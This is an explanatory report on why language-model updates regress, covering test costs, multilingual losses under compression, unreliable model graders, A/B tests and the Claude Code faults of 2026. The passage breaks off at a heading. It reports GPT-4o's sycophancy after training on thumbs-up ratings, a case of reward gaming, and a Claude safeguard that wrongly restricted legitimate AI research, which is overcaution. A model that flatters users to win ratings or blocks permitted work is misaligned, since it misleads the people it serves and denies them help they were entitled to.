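A provider could catch such losses by running a test with long inputs on every update, but this is expensive. A set of 500 items of 500,000 tokens each contains 250 million input tokens, which would cost $1,250 at Opus 4.7's launch price of $5 per million. At the same price, 500 questions of 500 tokens each would cost $1.25. The long test would have cost more on Opus 4.6, because at launch Anthropic charged $10 per million for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

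A provider that wants to test every serving path has to repeat the run on each server configuration.

| Input price per million tokens | One run | 20 server configurations |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| $5 (Opus 4.7 at launch) | $1,250 | $25,000 |
| $10 (Opus 4.6 at launch, prompts over 200,000 tokens) | $2,500 | $50,000 |

At $5, a daily run on all 20 configurations would cost about $9 million a year. If the model uses 64,000 tokens of thinking on each item, the output adds $800 to each run at Opus 4.7's launch price of $25 per million output tokens. A provider that runs its own model presumably pays less than these customer prices, but it still has to take chips away from paying work.

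Testers can reduce the cost by skipping servers that never receive long requests. They can also ask ten questions about each of 50 texts instead of using 500 separate texts, so that prompt caching covers the text for the other nine questions. At Opus 4.6's launch prices, cached tokens in long prompts cost a tenth as much as new ones, which would cut the cost of a run from $2,500 to about $475 plus storage charges. However, the ten results for each text are no longer independent. If the server makes a mistake when it first processes the text, all ten answers may suffer, and a rare fault could look common.

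Using fewer items saves the most money. Testing 50 items costs $125 per configuration at $5 per million tokens, or $2,500 for all 20 configurations. That would be enough to detect a loss as large as the one on MRCR, but not a loss of three points.

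## Regressions in languages other than English

Models split some languages into many more tokens than others, so the same text can use more of a token limit in one language than in another. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) measured an average of 1.28 tokens per English word and 3.23 per Lithuanian word in Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. If an update cut a server's budget for stored results to 64,000 tokens, English users would start to lose text at about 50,000 words and Lithuanian users at about 20,000. This is one of several ways an update can make a model worse in one language without English speakers noticing.

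### Why some languages are easier to damage

Most languages supply very little training text. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, while English makes up 42.6%. A model can still write in a language with little training text, but it probably chooses many tokens by a narrower margin than in English. For example, if the right token outscores the runner-up by 3 points in English and by 0.5 points in Lithuanian, an update that shifts the difference by 1 point can change the model's choice in Lithuanian but not in English.

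In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B by deleting half of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. When the pruned model could no longer produce an answer but could still pick it from a list, the answer's first token often still ranked near the top of all possible tokens, with a median rank of 3.5. On a smaller set of questions, adding one worked example to the prompt cut the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5, so the model still had much of the knowledge.

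Splitting words into more tokens also makes errors more likely, because each token can be wrong. If an update introduces an error at one token in a thousand, a 100-word reply from Qwen3-30B has a 12% chance of containing at least one error in English (1 − 0.999¹²⁸) and a 28% chance in Lithuanian (1 − 0.999³²³). The real difference may be smaller, since the last tokens of a word are often easy to predict from the first.

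A third cause is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour a provider wants. Training on mostly English examples can make a model worse at Swahili, just as training on short chats can make it worse at handling long texts. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most vulnerable to forgetting. Its experiments used translation, so they are only a rough guide to chatbots.

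### Compression guided by English text

Providers can also compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest version, with N bits per weight, the step between neighbouring values is

s = largest weight in the group / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1),

and every weight moves to the nearest multiple of s. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.

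Better methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text, called a calibration set, through the model to work out which weights matter most or how to compensate for the rounding. According to *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026), engineers overwhelmingly use English calibration sets, even for multilingual models.

Pruning deletes parts of the model altogether. In a mixture of experts, a method named REAP gives each part, or expert, the score

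average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output),

taken over the calibration tokens that the router sends to that expert. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and goes first, even if another language depends on it.

Rasymas and Kvedaras, of the web-hosting company Hostinger, removed a quarter of the experts from four open models with 26 to 35 billion weights each, after calibrating on English text. They then asked the models the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in English and Lithuanian. The median loss in accuracy was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing among four options.

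Calibrating on English and on Lithuanian kept 90 to 94% of the same experts, so the damage came from a small number of them. In the last layers, eight experts received 55 to 72% of the expert selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 19 to 39% for English, and English calibration removed some of those experts. When Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated on Lithuanian text instead, most of the loss disappeared and English comprehension did not get significantly worse. This worked only for moderate pruning. Models with half of their experts removed still lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian.

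*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) proposes repairing a compressed model with a small correction for each language. The server detects the language of a request and applies the matching correction. On two small models, this recovered 28% and 17% of the accuracy that languages other than English had lost. The method would also add a setting that could fail for only one language, for example if the detector mistook Ukrainian for Russian.

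### How large the losses are

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, which quantized models from the AI company Cohere. With 4 bits per weight, a 35-billion-parameter model lost 2.2% of its score on mathematical word problems in English and an average of 13.1% in five other languages. A 103-billion-parameter model lost more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%). On other automatic tests, languages with less text on the web tended to lose more, and the link was strongest under the crudest compression.

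The paper is best known for its finding that automatic tests greatly understate the damage. For the 103-billion-parameter model, the tests measured a loss of 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while the losses in human ratings were 16.6% and 16.0%. These percentages seem to measure different things. The automatic figure is the change in a test score, while the human figure appears to be the change in how often raters preferred the compressed model, relative to the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. If so, a loss of 16.6% means that the compressed model won about 42% of comparisons. With 150 prompts per language, chance alone could easily shift a win rate by 4 points. On an easier set of prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model. The raters probably did notice damage that the tests missed, but the gap between 1.7% and 16% doesn't show how much.

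Later experiments have produced conflicting results about which languages are affected. The table includes results from *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), which tested small models under a 4-bit method that needs no calibration text.

| Source | Model and compression | Test | Points lost in English | Points lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasymas and Kvedaras | Qwen3-30B, a quarter of experts removed | Reading comprehension | 1.0 | Lithuanian 67.6 |
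| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, half of weights removed | Open questions | 1.1 | Swahili 21.3 |
| Thomas | Qwen2.5-3B, 3 bits per weight | Multiple-choice exam | 22.9 | Japanese 21.4, Korean 21.9 |
| Soualhi | Gemma 4 E4B, 4 bits per weight | Multiple-choice exam | 4.3 | Arabic 11.4, Hindi 3.9 |
| Soualhi | Gemma 4 E2B, 4 bits per weight | Multiple-choice exam | 4.9 | Arabic 0.7, Hindi 4.3 |

In Thomas's figures, exam scores fell by similar amounts in English (64.7% to 41.8%) and Korean (50.0% to 28.1%). The exam has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Measured from that level, English kept 42% of its lead over guessing and Korean kept 12%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, differed more between languages, rising by a factor of 1.35 in English, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic.

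Large models under mild compression seem much less prone to these regressions. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam. The calibration language made no significant difference to the model's scores in English or Norwegian. The multiple-choice test forced the model to pick a valid option with its first token, which can hide damage, but free-form questions gave the same result. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, found that the choice of calibration language changed translation scores by at most 0.2 points at 4 bits, but that it helped at 2 bits. In a study by Chimoto and colleagues, multilingual calibration raised the average on a multilingual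 exam from 48.90 to 50.45, but this gain was about as large as its margin of error.

Still, 4-bit compression can harm some languages more than others, whatever the calibration text. In Marie and Fujita's tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with a method that uses no calibration lost 0.3 points when translating French into English and 9.7 when translating Malayalam into English. It lost only 2.0 when translating English into Malayalam. Lithuanian showed the opposite pattern under pruning, with the largest losses in translation into Lithuanian. A team that tests translation in only one direction could miss such losses.

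Later work supports Marchisio and colleagues' general finding that compression can hurt performance more in some languages than in English, especially for small models and heavy compression. Their finding that languages in non-Latin scripts suffer most has less support. Lithuanian uses the Latin alphabet, and in Soualhi's tests Hindi did about as well as English in both Gemma models. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression hurt multilingual scores more than English ones but found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training data. In *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), which tested compressed models on a company's own tasks, only 9 of 40 comparisons showed significantly more damage outside English, and 8 of those came from a single task. Arabic lost 11.4 points in one Gemma model and 0.7 in the smaller one, so engineers can't rely on results from a closely related model and have to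 test each language on each compressed version.

### Translated exams and tests written in the language

The usual way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English exam. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Global MMLU extends it to 42 languages, and OpenAI's MMMLU has professional translations into 14. Using the same questions makes comparisons between languages fairer, because the questions are equally hard, at least before translation.

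Translation can make a question impossible to answer. Borgersen and Goodwin give the example "When was the last time ku won the championship?", which refers to the University of Kansas basketball team. The Llama model answered it in English but failed on the Norwegian version, in which nothing suggests that the question is about American college sport.

Translation errors like this matter less for finding regressions than for comparing languages. If a bad translation makes a question unanswerable, both the old and the new version of a model will usually get it wrong, so the error won't create a false regression. It does make the test less sensitive. If 10% of the Norwegian questions are broken in this way, a real loss of 5 points will show up as 4.5. A regression test also doesn't need matching questions across languages, because it compares two versions on the same questions. A Swahili test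 written by Swahili speakers can do this even if it has no English equivalent.

Native tests also cover things that translated ones miss. Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, has both translated questions and questions written for each language and culture. Soualhi found that 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score by 11.65 points on the translated Swahili questions but by only 1.0 on the native ones. He suggests that compression damaged the model's ability to translate questions into English, the language it reasons in, but not its knowledge of Swahili. The evidence for this is thin, because the percentages fit a set of 103 translated questions, which would make the loss 12 questions. The model also sampled its answers at random, which adds noise.

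The form of a question may matter more than who wrote it. Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B and retested it on questions it had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form. The pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from a list for 39% of the Swahili questions, 50% of the Bengali ones and 12% of the English ones. A multiple-choice exam would have counted all of these as correct. It would therefore have understated the damage most in the languages that pruning harmed most.

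### Models that grade other languages poorly

Hiring native speakers to grade open-ended answers is expensive, so testers often use another language model instead. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as graders on five tasks in 25 languages and measured how consistent their judgements were across languages. Fleiss' kappa averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was particularly poor in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it.

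Suppose a grader marks any answer correctly with probability a, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model answers a share q of questions correctly, the grader will pass a share

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)q.

If a grader is right with probability a, the measured success rate changes by only 2a − 1 times as much as the true rate. A 10-point loss would look like 9 points with a grader that is right 95% of the time in English, but like 3 points with one that is right 65% of the time in Yoruba. The regression seems smaller in the language where the grader is worse, and may well be indistinguishable from noise.

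Testers could correct for this if they knew *a* for each language, but they often don't. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such tests, lists one study that used an English benchmark as evidence that its grader was reliable, and others that reported a single figure for several languages combined. Graders can also disagree with people about which version is better. On Marchisio and colleagues' easier prompts, GPT-4 chose the 4-bit model's Japanese replies in about 42% of comparisons, while human raters chose them in 51%. Part of that gap may be chance, but a provider relying on GPT-4 alone would have recorded a regression that Japanese speakers did not see.

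### Averages over languages, and scores relative to English

An average over languages hides a loss in one of them. By the dilution formula, if a model loses 20 points in Lithuanian and nothing elsewhere, its average over 42 equally weighted languages falls by 0.48 points. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns developers not to let a multilingual average hide a severe failure in one language. Marie and Fujita reject averaging translation scores across languages altogether, arguing that the scales are not comparable between language pairs and that averaging inflates the results of languages with plenty of data.

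Providers publish some results by language. In 2024, OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English, 62.1 in Swahili and 6.1 in Amharic on one set of about 520 questions per language. The Amharic score was already so low that this test could not have detected a regression in Amharic from that version.

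*Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives Global MMLU scores by language for recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, so it shows how far a language lags behind English but can mislead anyone comparing versions. For example, a version that got worse at Swahili would have a higher relative score if its English score fell by a larger percentage. A version that stayed the same at Swahili would have a lower relative score if its English score rose.

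| | English | Swahili | Swahili relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 | 81 | 90.0% |
| New version, worse at both | 85 | 77 | 90.6% |
| New version, better at English only | 93 | 81 | 87.1% |

When Rasymas and Kvedaras removed half the experts from Gemma 4, the gap between English and Lithuanian was sometimes close to zero because the model was guessing in both languages. Reporting each language's own score for the old and new versions avoids this problem. Anthropic's page covers only some of the languages Claude can use, and Anthropic advises customers to test the ones they need.

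### Updates that made a named language worse

The compression experiments create worse versions on purpose, but a regression has also been documented in a new release of *XProvence*, a small model that shortens documents by deleting irrelevant parts before a chatbot reads them. *Lost in Compression* (2026) found that the first version, trained on text originally written in many languages, worked as well in other languages as in English. The second version, trained on translated text, deleted too much from Chinese documents and at aggressive settings deleted everything. A product that upgraded at those settings could have sent its chatbot an empty document for a Chinese question, leaving the chatbot to answer from memory. Testing the chatbot alone would not have revealed the problem.

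Language models are generally improving in languages other than English. *M-GATE* (2026), which compared 82 model configurations on translation, found that newer models had narrowed the gap between languages with much training data and those with little. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that newer models are better at carrying their abilities over to other languages. But *M-GATE* compares different models released at different times, so it can't show whether any one product got worse at a language such as Tamil between two updates.

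A direct comparison needs the same tests on successive versions of one model. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open European model, compares versions this way for the EU's 24 official languages. The new version improved on multilingual reasoning, while translation quality stayed essentially the same. The headline figures are averages, which could hide a loss in one language, but an appendix gives results by language.

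Postmortems are a poor guide to how often language-specific regressions happen. Anthropic's 2025 report and OpenAI's 2024 report trace their faults to routing, chips and software, but a provider can only report a fault it has found. A small decline in a model's Lithuanian after an update may produce few complaints, and engineers may attribute those to the model's usual weakness in the language. If the decline comes from a new model that is better overall, the provider may regard it as a tradeoff and never open an incident.

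### Foreign text in English replies

In 2025, a faulty server setting at Anthropic put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies. The fault affected people writing in English and came from the servers, so it isn't evidence of how well the model writes Thai. A program can easily detect this kind of fault by looking for characters from an unexpected writing system.

Checking whether a model replies in the language of the prompt misses most of what happens when it gets worse at a language. Marchisio and colleagues ran this check using a program that identifies the language of each line. After 4-bit quantization, the 35-billion-parameter model still passed 98.3% of the time outside English, compared with 98.7% before, but its mathematics score in languages other than English had fallen by 13.1%.

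Severe damage is easier to spot. Rasymas and Kvedaras' pruned models sometimes switched to English in the middle of a Lithuanian reply, failed to stop, invented word forms or got the accented letters wrong. Lithuanian has nine letters with marks, such as ė and š, so engineers could easily count how often they appear in replies before and after an update. A sudden fall would warn them that the model's Lithuanian had got worse, though the count would miss factual errors in correctly spelled replies.

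## A/B tests, staged rollouts and settings that reach only some users

Providers deliberately divide their users to try a change on some people before giving it to the rest. Two colleagues with the same subscription and the same model can therefore be using different software, and the product may get worse for one but not the other.

### How an account lands in an experiment group

Most experiment systems work out an account's group from its ID, so they don't need a list of who is in which group. They use a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For example, a system might join the account's ID to a fixed string called a salt, hash the result and keep the last three digits. This puts every account in one of 1,000 buckets, and engineers might give a new version to buckets 0 to 49, which hold 5% of accounts. An account stays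 in the same bucket, so the same person keeps the new version until the engineers change the rule, often weeks later. If the version is faulty, the fault affects the same few people all the time, as it does when a load balancer picks a server once per user.

Spotify (2021) chooses its salt only once, so its buckets never change. For each experiment it draws a random sample of buckets, then randomly assigns the users in them to versions. Drawing buckets at random avoids exposing the same users to every faulty change, which would happen if a company always tested its newest changes on buckets 0 to 49.

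This works only if the identifier is stable. Microsoft warns experimenters that IDs stored in browser cookies are not stable, since a user who clears the cookies can land in the other group. Account IDs are more stable, but someone with a personal and a work account can be in both groups at once.

Twenty experiments with two versions each allow over a million combinations (2²⁰), as 20 on-off flags do. By the same calculation, Dmitriev (2016), of Microsoft, got over a billion variants of the search engine Bing, where each user was in 30 or more experiments at a time. If each of 20 experiments split users evenly, two colleagues would have about one chance in a million of sharing all their settings. Matches are more likely when test groups are small. If each of 20 new versions goes to 5% of accounts, 36% of accounts get none of them (0.95²⁰), but two colleagues still have identical settings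 only 14% of the time.

Feature flags add to the differences between users' setups, especially when they stay in place after the tests they were made for. So do releases of programs that run on users' computers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of Claude Code on both April 17 and April 18, and the last part of the version number rose from 101 to 116 between April 10 and April 20. Colleagues who update a week apart may therefore be running versions more than ten releases apart.

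### Experiments that interact

*Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*, by O'Brien and Tang (2011), describes how Google assigns users to each experiment independently so that many can run at once. This works well when the changes don't affect each other. Suppose new versions A and B each go to 5% of accounts and do no harm alone, but together raise the failure rate from 5% to 25%. Only 0.25% of accounts have both. Each test group fails 6% of the time instead of 5%, because one in 20 of its accounts also has the other version, so each team may conclude that its own change is slightly bad. Sorting accounts by both settings would show that the combination causes the extra failures, but 20 experiments form 190 pairs, and a fault may need three settings at once.

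Experiment software can keep such changes apart. Statsig's documentation page *Layers* describes a pool of users divided among several experiments so that nobody is in more than one. Each experiment then gets fewer users. The separation also only postpones the problem, because if A and B both do well and the company launches both, everyone gets an untested combination.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

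In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the same model directly through the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box in Claude Code, and users could choose another level. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, telling users on March 6 that their choice would carry over to the next session. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people kept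 the default. The company restored the high default on April 7 and said lowering it had been the wrong tradeoff.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change to sessions left idle for more than an hour. By then the prompt cache no longer holds the conversation, so the server has to process the whole history again. In a discussion of the postmortem on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Cherny explained that a user returning to a 900,000-token session would use up a significant part of their usage allowance with one message. (The news site InfoQ identifies him as the source in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.) His team tried giving users advice, then tried removing old tool results, messages or reasoning from the resumed conversation. Removing the reasoning worked best.

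Claude Code was meant to remove Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and each API request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost its reasoning for the current task as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The removals also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

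On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the limit on April 20. Anthropic attributes the harm to the limit in combination with other prompt changes but doesn't explain the mechanism. The text a model writes between tool calls stays in the conversation and may serve as working notes.

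| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Idle-session bug | Length limit | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | | | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 7 to 9 | | Yes | | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 10 to 15 | | | | None |
| April 16 to 19 | | | Yes | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower default effort and the idle-session bug overlapped for 12 days. During that time, a user who kept the default and left sessions open over lunch would have had both problems, while a colleague who chose high effort and started a new session for each task would have noticed neither. Both problems had ended by April 10, but a new one began on April 16 and affected both users. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

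It's difficult to tell how much worse Claude Code became overall. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude became more likely to edit code before reading it and reasoned less deeply. That fits lower effort and lost reasoning, though one set of sessions can't show how common the change was. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) cites a security firm's chief executive, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined defects, security issues and completion rates into one figure. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, 51% by Opus 4.1 and 50% by Sonnet 4.5, but these differences are too small to show a decline.

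### Why Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the idle-session bug

The change passed all of Anthropic's usual checks, including code review and daily use by its own staff. After complaints arrived, the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments complicated the investigation.

One was a server-side experiment, run only for staff, on how the system queues messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who suspected their internal build was hiding the bug could switch to the public build and still not see it. Anthropic did not say whether the display change also suppressed the bug for customers. If it did, the bug reached only a minority of the command-line sessions that had been idle.

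Repeated attempts don't help much here. Suppose the display change hides the bug in 80% of sessions. If each session is assigned at random, a tester who tries five idle sessions has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing the bug. If the assignment depends on the tester's account or computer, the chance is 80% however often they try. Each try also takes an hour of waiting.

Engineers had little reason to suspect the display change. It may or may not have been the setting that Anthropic introduced in February to hide thinking from the screen. Cherny, posting as bcherny, told users that this setting affected only the interface, not the thinking itself. A display change can be harmless in itself and still alter which requests trigger a bug elsewhere.

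Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew there was a bug, so the test is little evidence of how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

### What A/B tests and canary releases miss

An A/B test compares the averages of two groups, so it dilutes a regression that affects only some users or sessions. Suppose that 4% of coding sessions sit idle for an hour and that a bug raises their failure rate from 10% to 30%. Across all sessions, the failure rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to put down to chance. If engineers compare only the idle sessions in the two groups, the difference is the full 20 points. Microsoft advises experimenters to count only the users whom a change will directly affect when they decide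 how large a test must be. Anthropic could have compared only idle sessions for its March 26 change, which was aimed at those sessions. The comparison is harder when nobody knows in advance which sessions a change will affect.

A canary group can also leave out all the affected requests. *How Google Does It*, by Vaish and Chen (2026), explains how Google tests changes to its operating systems, compilers and shared code by turning them on for 1% of its machines and comparing those machines with another 1%. The two groups need the same mix of machine types. When the mix differed in just two clusters, the results were off by 0.2 to 0.3%, enough to invalidate a test of an improvement below 1%. Google therefore gives each group its proportional share of every machine generation in each cluster and rebalances the groups from time to time.

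A small canary can't include rare hardware in proportion to its share of the fleet. If a provider has 1,000 servers and a change breaks replies on a chip type found in only ten of them, a proportional 1% canary would need a tenth of one such server. Ten servers chosen at random will include none of that type about 90% of the time. Engineers can add at least one server of each type by hand, but the rare server's failures will barely affect the canary's average.

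Google judges infrastructure changes by the work that each application completes, such as search queries per second, and by crashes and timeouts. Like response times, these can look normal while a model's replies get worse. Google also runs A/A tests, which compare two groups with no difference between them, to learn how much results vary by chance, and it trusts only changes well above that variation. This is sensible for deciding whether an improvement is real, but a regression in 1% of traffic will usually be smaller than the chance variation.

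Vaish and Chen use several weeks of data so that daily fluctuations don't distort the comparison. Some regressions take that long to appear, but how long a canary must run depends mostly on how much data the affected group produces. A canary limited to staff can miss regressions that affect customers. Anthropic's employees differed from its customers in the build they used and the experiments they were in, and probably also in how they worked.

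### GPT-4o's favourable A/B test

An A/B test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update went to all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users, so the regression wasn't limited to some of them, but it shows how a positive average result in an A/B test can hide serious harm.

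OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test did little to check the training because it judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, and the model was likely to score well on that whether or not its answers had improved.

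The small group of users in the test seemed to like the new version, and offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation to check this. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, summarises a New York Times account that is less flattering to OpenAI. The version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because people who had it came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway for the sake of engagement. The two accounts agree that OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts, but differ on whether it misread the numbers or simply wanted the engagement.

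Splitting the ratings by type of user might not have revealed the problem, because a person whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well give the reply a thumbs-up and come back the next day. The most harmed group can therefore have the best scores, whereas in most of the cases described so far, the affected users get worse replies and dislike them. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder's summary doesn't tie these cases to the April update, and OpenAI's chief executive was already receiving worrying emails about such conversations in March.

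OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Someone may enjoy a week of praise and, months later, regret a decision it led to. To measure slow effects, Bing's experimenters kept a holdout group of 10% of eligible users out of all experiments and replaced the group once a year. Comparing such a group with everybody else shows the combined effect of many changes over months, though only on the things that the company measures.

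### Experiments that users learned about afterwards

On April 22, 2026, Willison noticed that Anthropic's pricing page no longer included Claude Code in the $20-a-month Pro plan (*Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, 2026). Anthropic had not announced the change and soon reversed it. According to Nolan, the company's head of growth said that it was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, and that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed its plans. One person on Hacker News objected that the small size of such a test seemed intended to limit public criticism. A small test also lets a company measure how many people will accept a worse offer while showing it to as few as possible. The test changed what people could buy but did not affect the quality of the replies.

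Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that restricted its use for developing frontier language models, and at first users could not see when these applied. After complaints, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguards visible. The restriction was a policy rather than an experiment, but to users it resembled a regression that affects only some people, because a researcher would get a worse reply than a colleague in another field and couldn't tell why. The spokesperson also warned of more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers, so some people outside the intended group would be restricted too.

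According to Nolan, Anthropic executives at first attributed the problems to changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use, and said the company had announced those changes in its public changelog. A changelog doesn't help users who never read it, and it couldn't have covered the bug, which Anthropic didn't know about. Users were angrier about the company's early replies, which had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, and the published evidence doesn't establish the motive, because lower effort and shorter prompts save computing power whatever the reason for them.

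InfoQ also reports as confirmed a Reddit user's claim that the length limit stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the wording of the withdrawn limit, which suggests that other instructions to be brief remained.

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Disclosing an A/B test is harder, because people may rate the product differently if they know they are in one. A provider could still record each account's experiment groups and show them on request, so two colleagues with opposite experiences could compare settings.

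### What a staged rollout does well

A staged rollout limits the harm a bad change can do before anyone understands it. A fault that reaches 1% of users for two days affects 1/750 as many user-days as one that reaches everyone for 15 days. Engineers can also use the people still on the old version as a control group.

The stages of a rollout have to last longer than it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it had reached all users by Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly removed much of the harm, and began a full rollback to the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

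How quickly engineers can reverse a faulty change depends on how they set up the test. When Google tests a change to shared code, it first marks the machines in the experiment and control groups, then adds the new code, which is active only on the experiment machines. If the code corrupts memory, the problem starts with a new release of a program, and going back to the previous release ends it. If the code were added first, several releases would already contain it, inactive, when the experiment began. The fault would then appear without a new release, and going back one version might not help because that version would contain the same code. Engineers would have to withdraw the experiment from the machines and restart every affected program.

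A test on a small group can still harm users outside it. On February 19, 2025, many ChatGPT users got blank replies for about an hour and a half. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes this to a misconfigured internal experiment that set off a surge of traffic and overloaded the servers that everyone shared. OpenAI temporarily cut off some free users to let the system recover. It later planned stricter approval for riskier experiments and automatic notices that tell engineers which experiments changed shortly before errors rose.

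Anthropic now promises to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Any change that could reduce the model's intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release. These measures would probably have caught the length limit, and might have shown how much users disliked medium effort. The idle-session change might not have had a soak period, because its developers regarded it as an efficiency improvement. Having more staff use the public build might not have exposed that change's bug either, because the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions there too.

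## Searching recorded attributes, and why the right one is often missing

In an A/B test, engineers know in advance which two groups to compare. When complaints arrive and nobody knows who is affected, they have to start from the records. If a provider logs properties of every request, such as chip type, region, app version and input length, a program can calculate the failure rate for each value of each property before and after a given date, then list the values where it rose most.

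### Counting the slices

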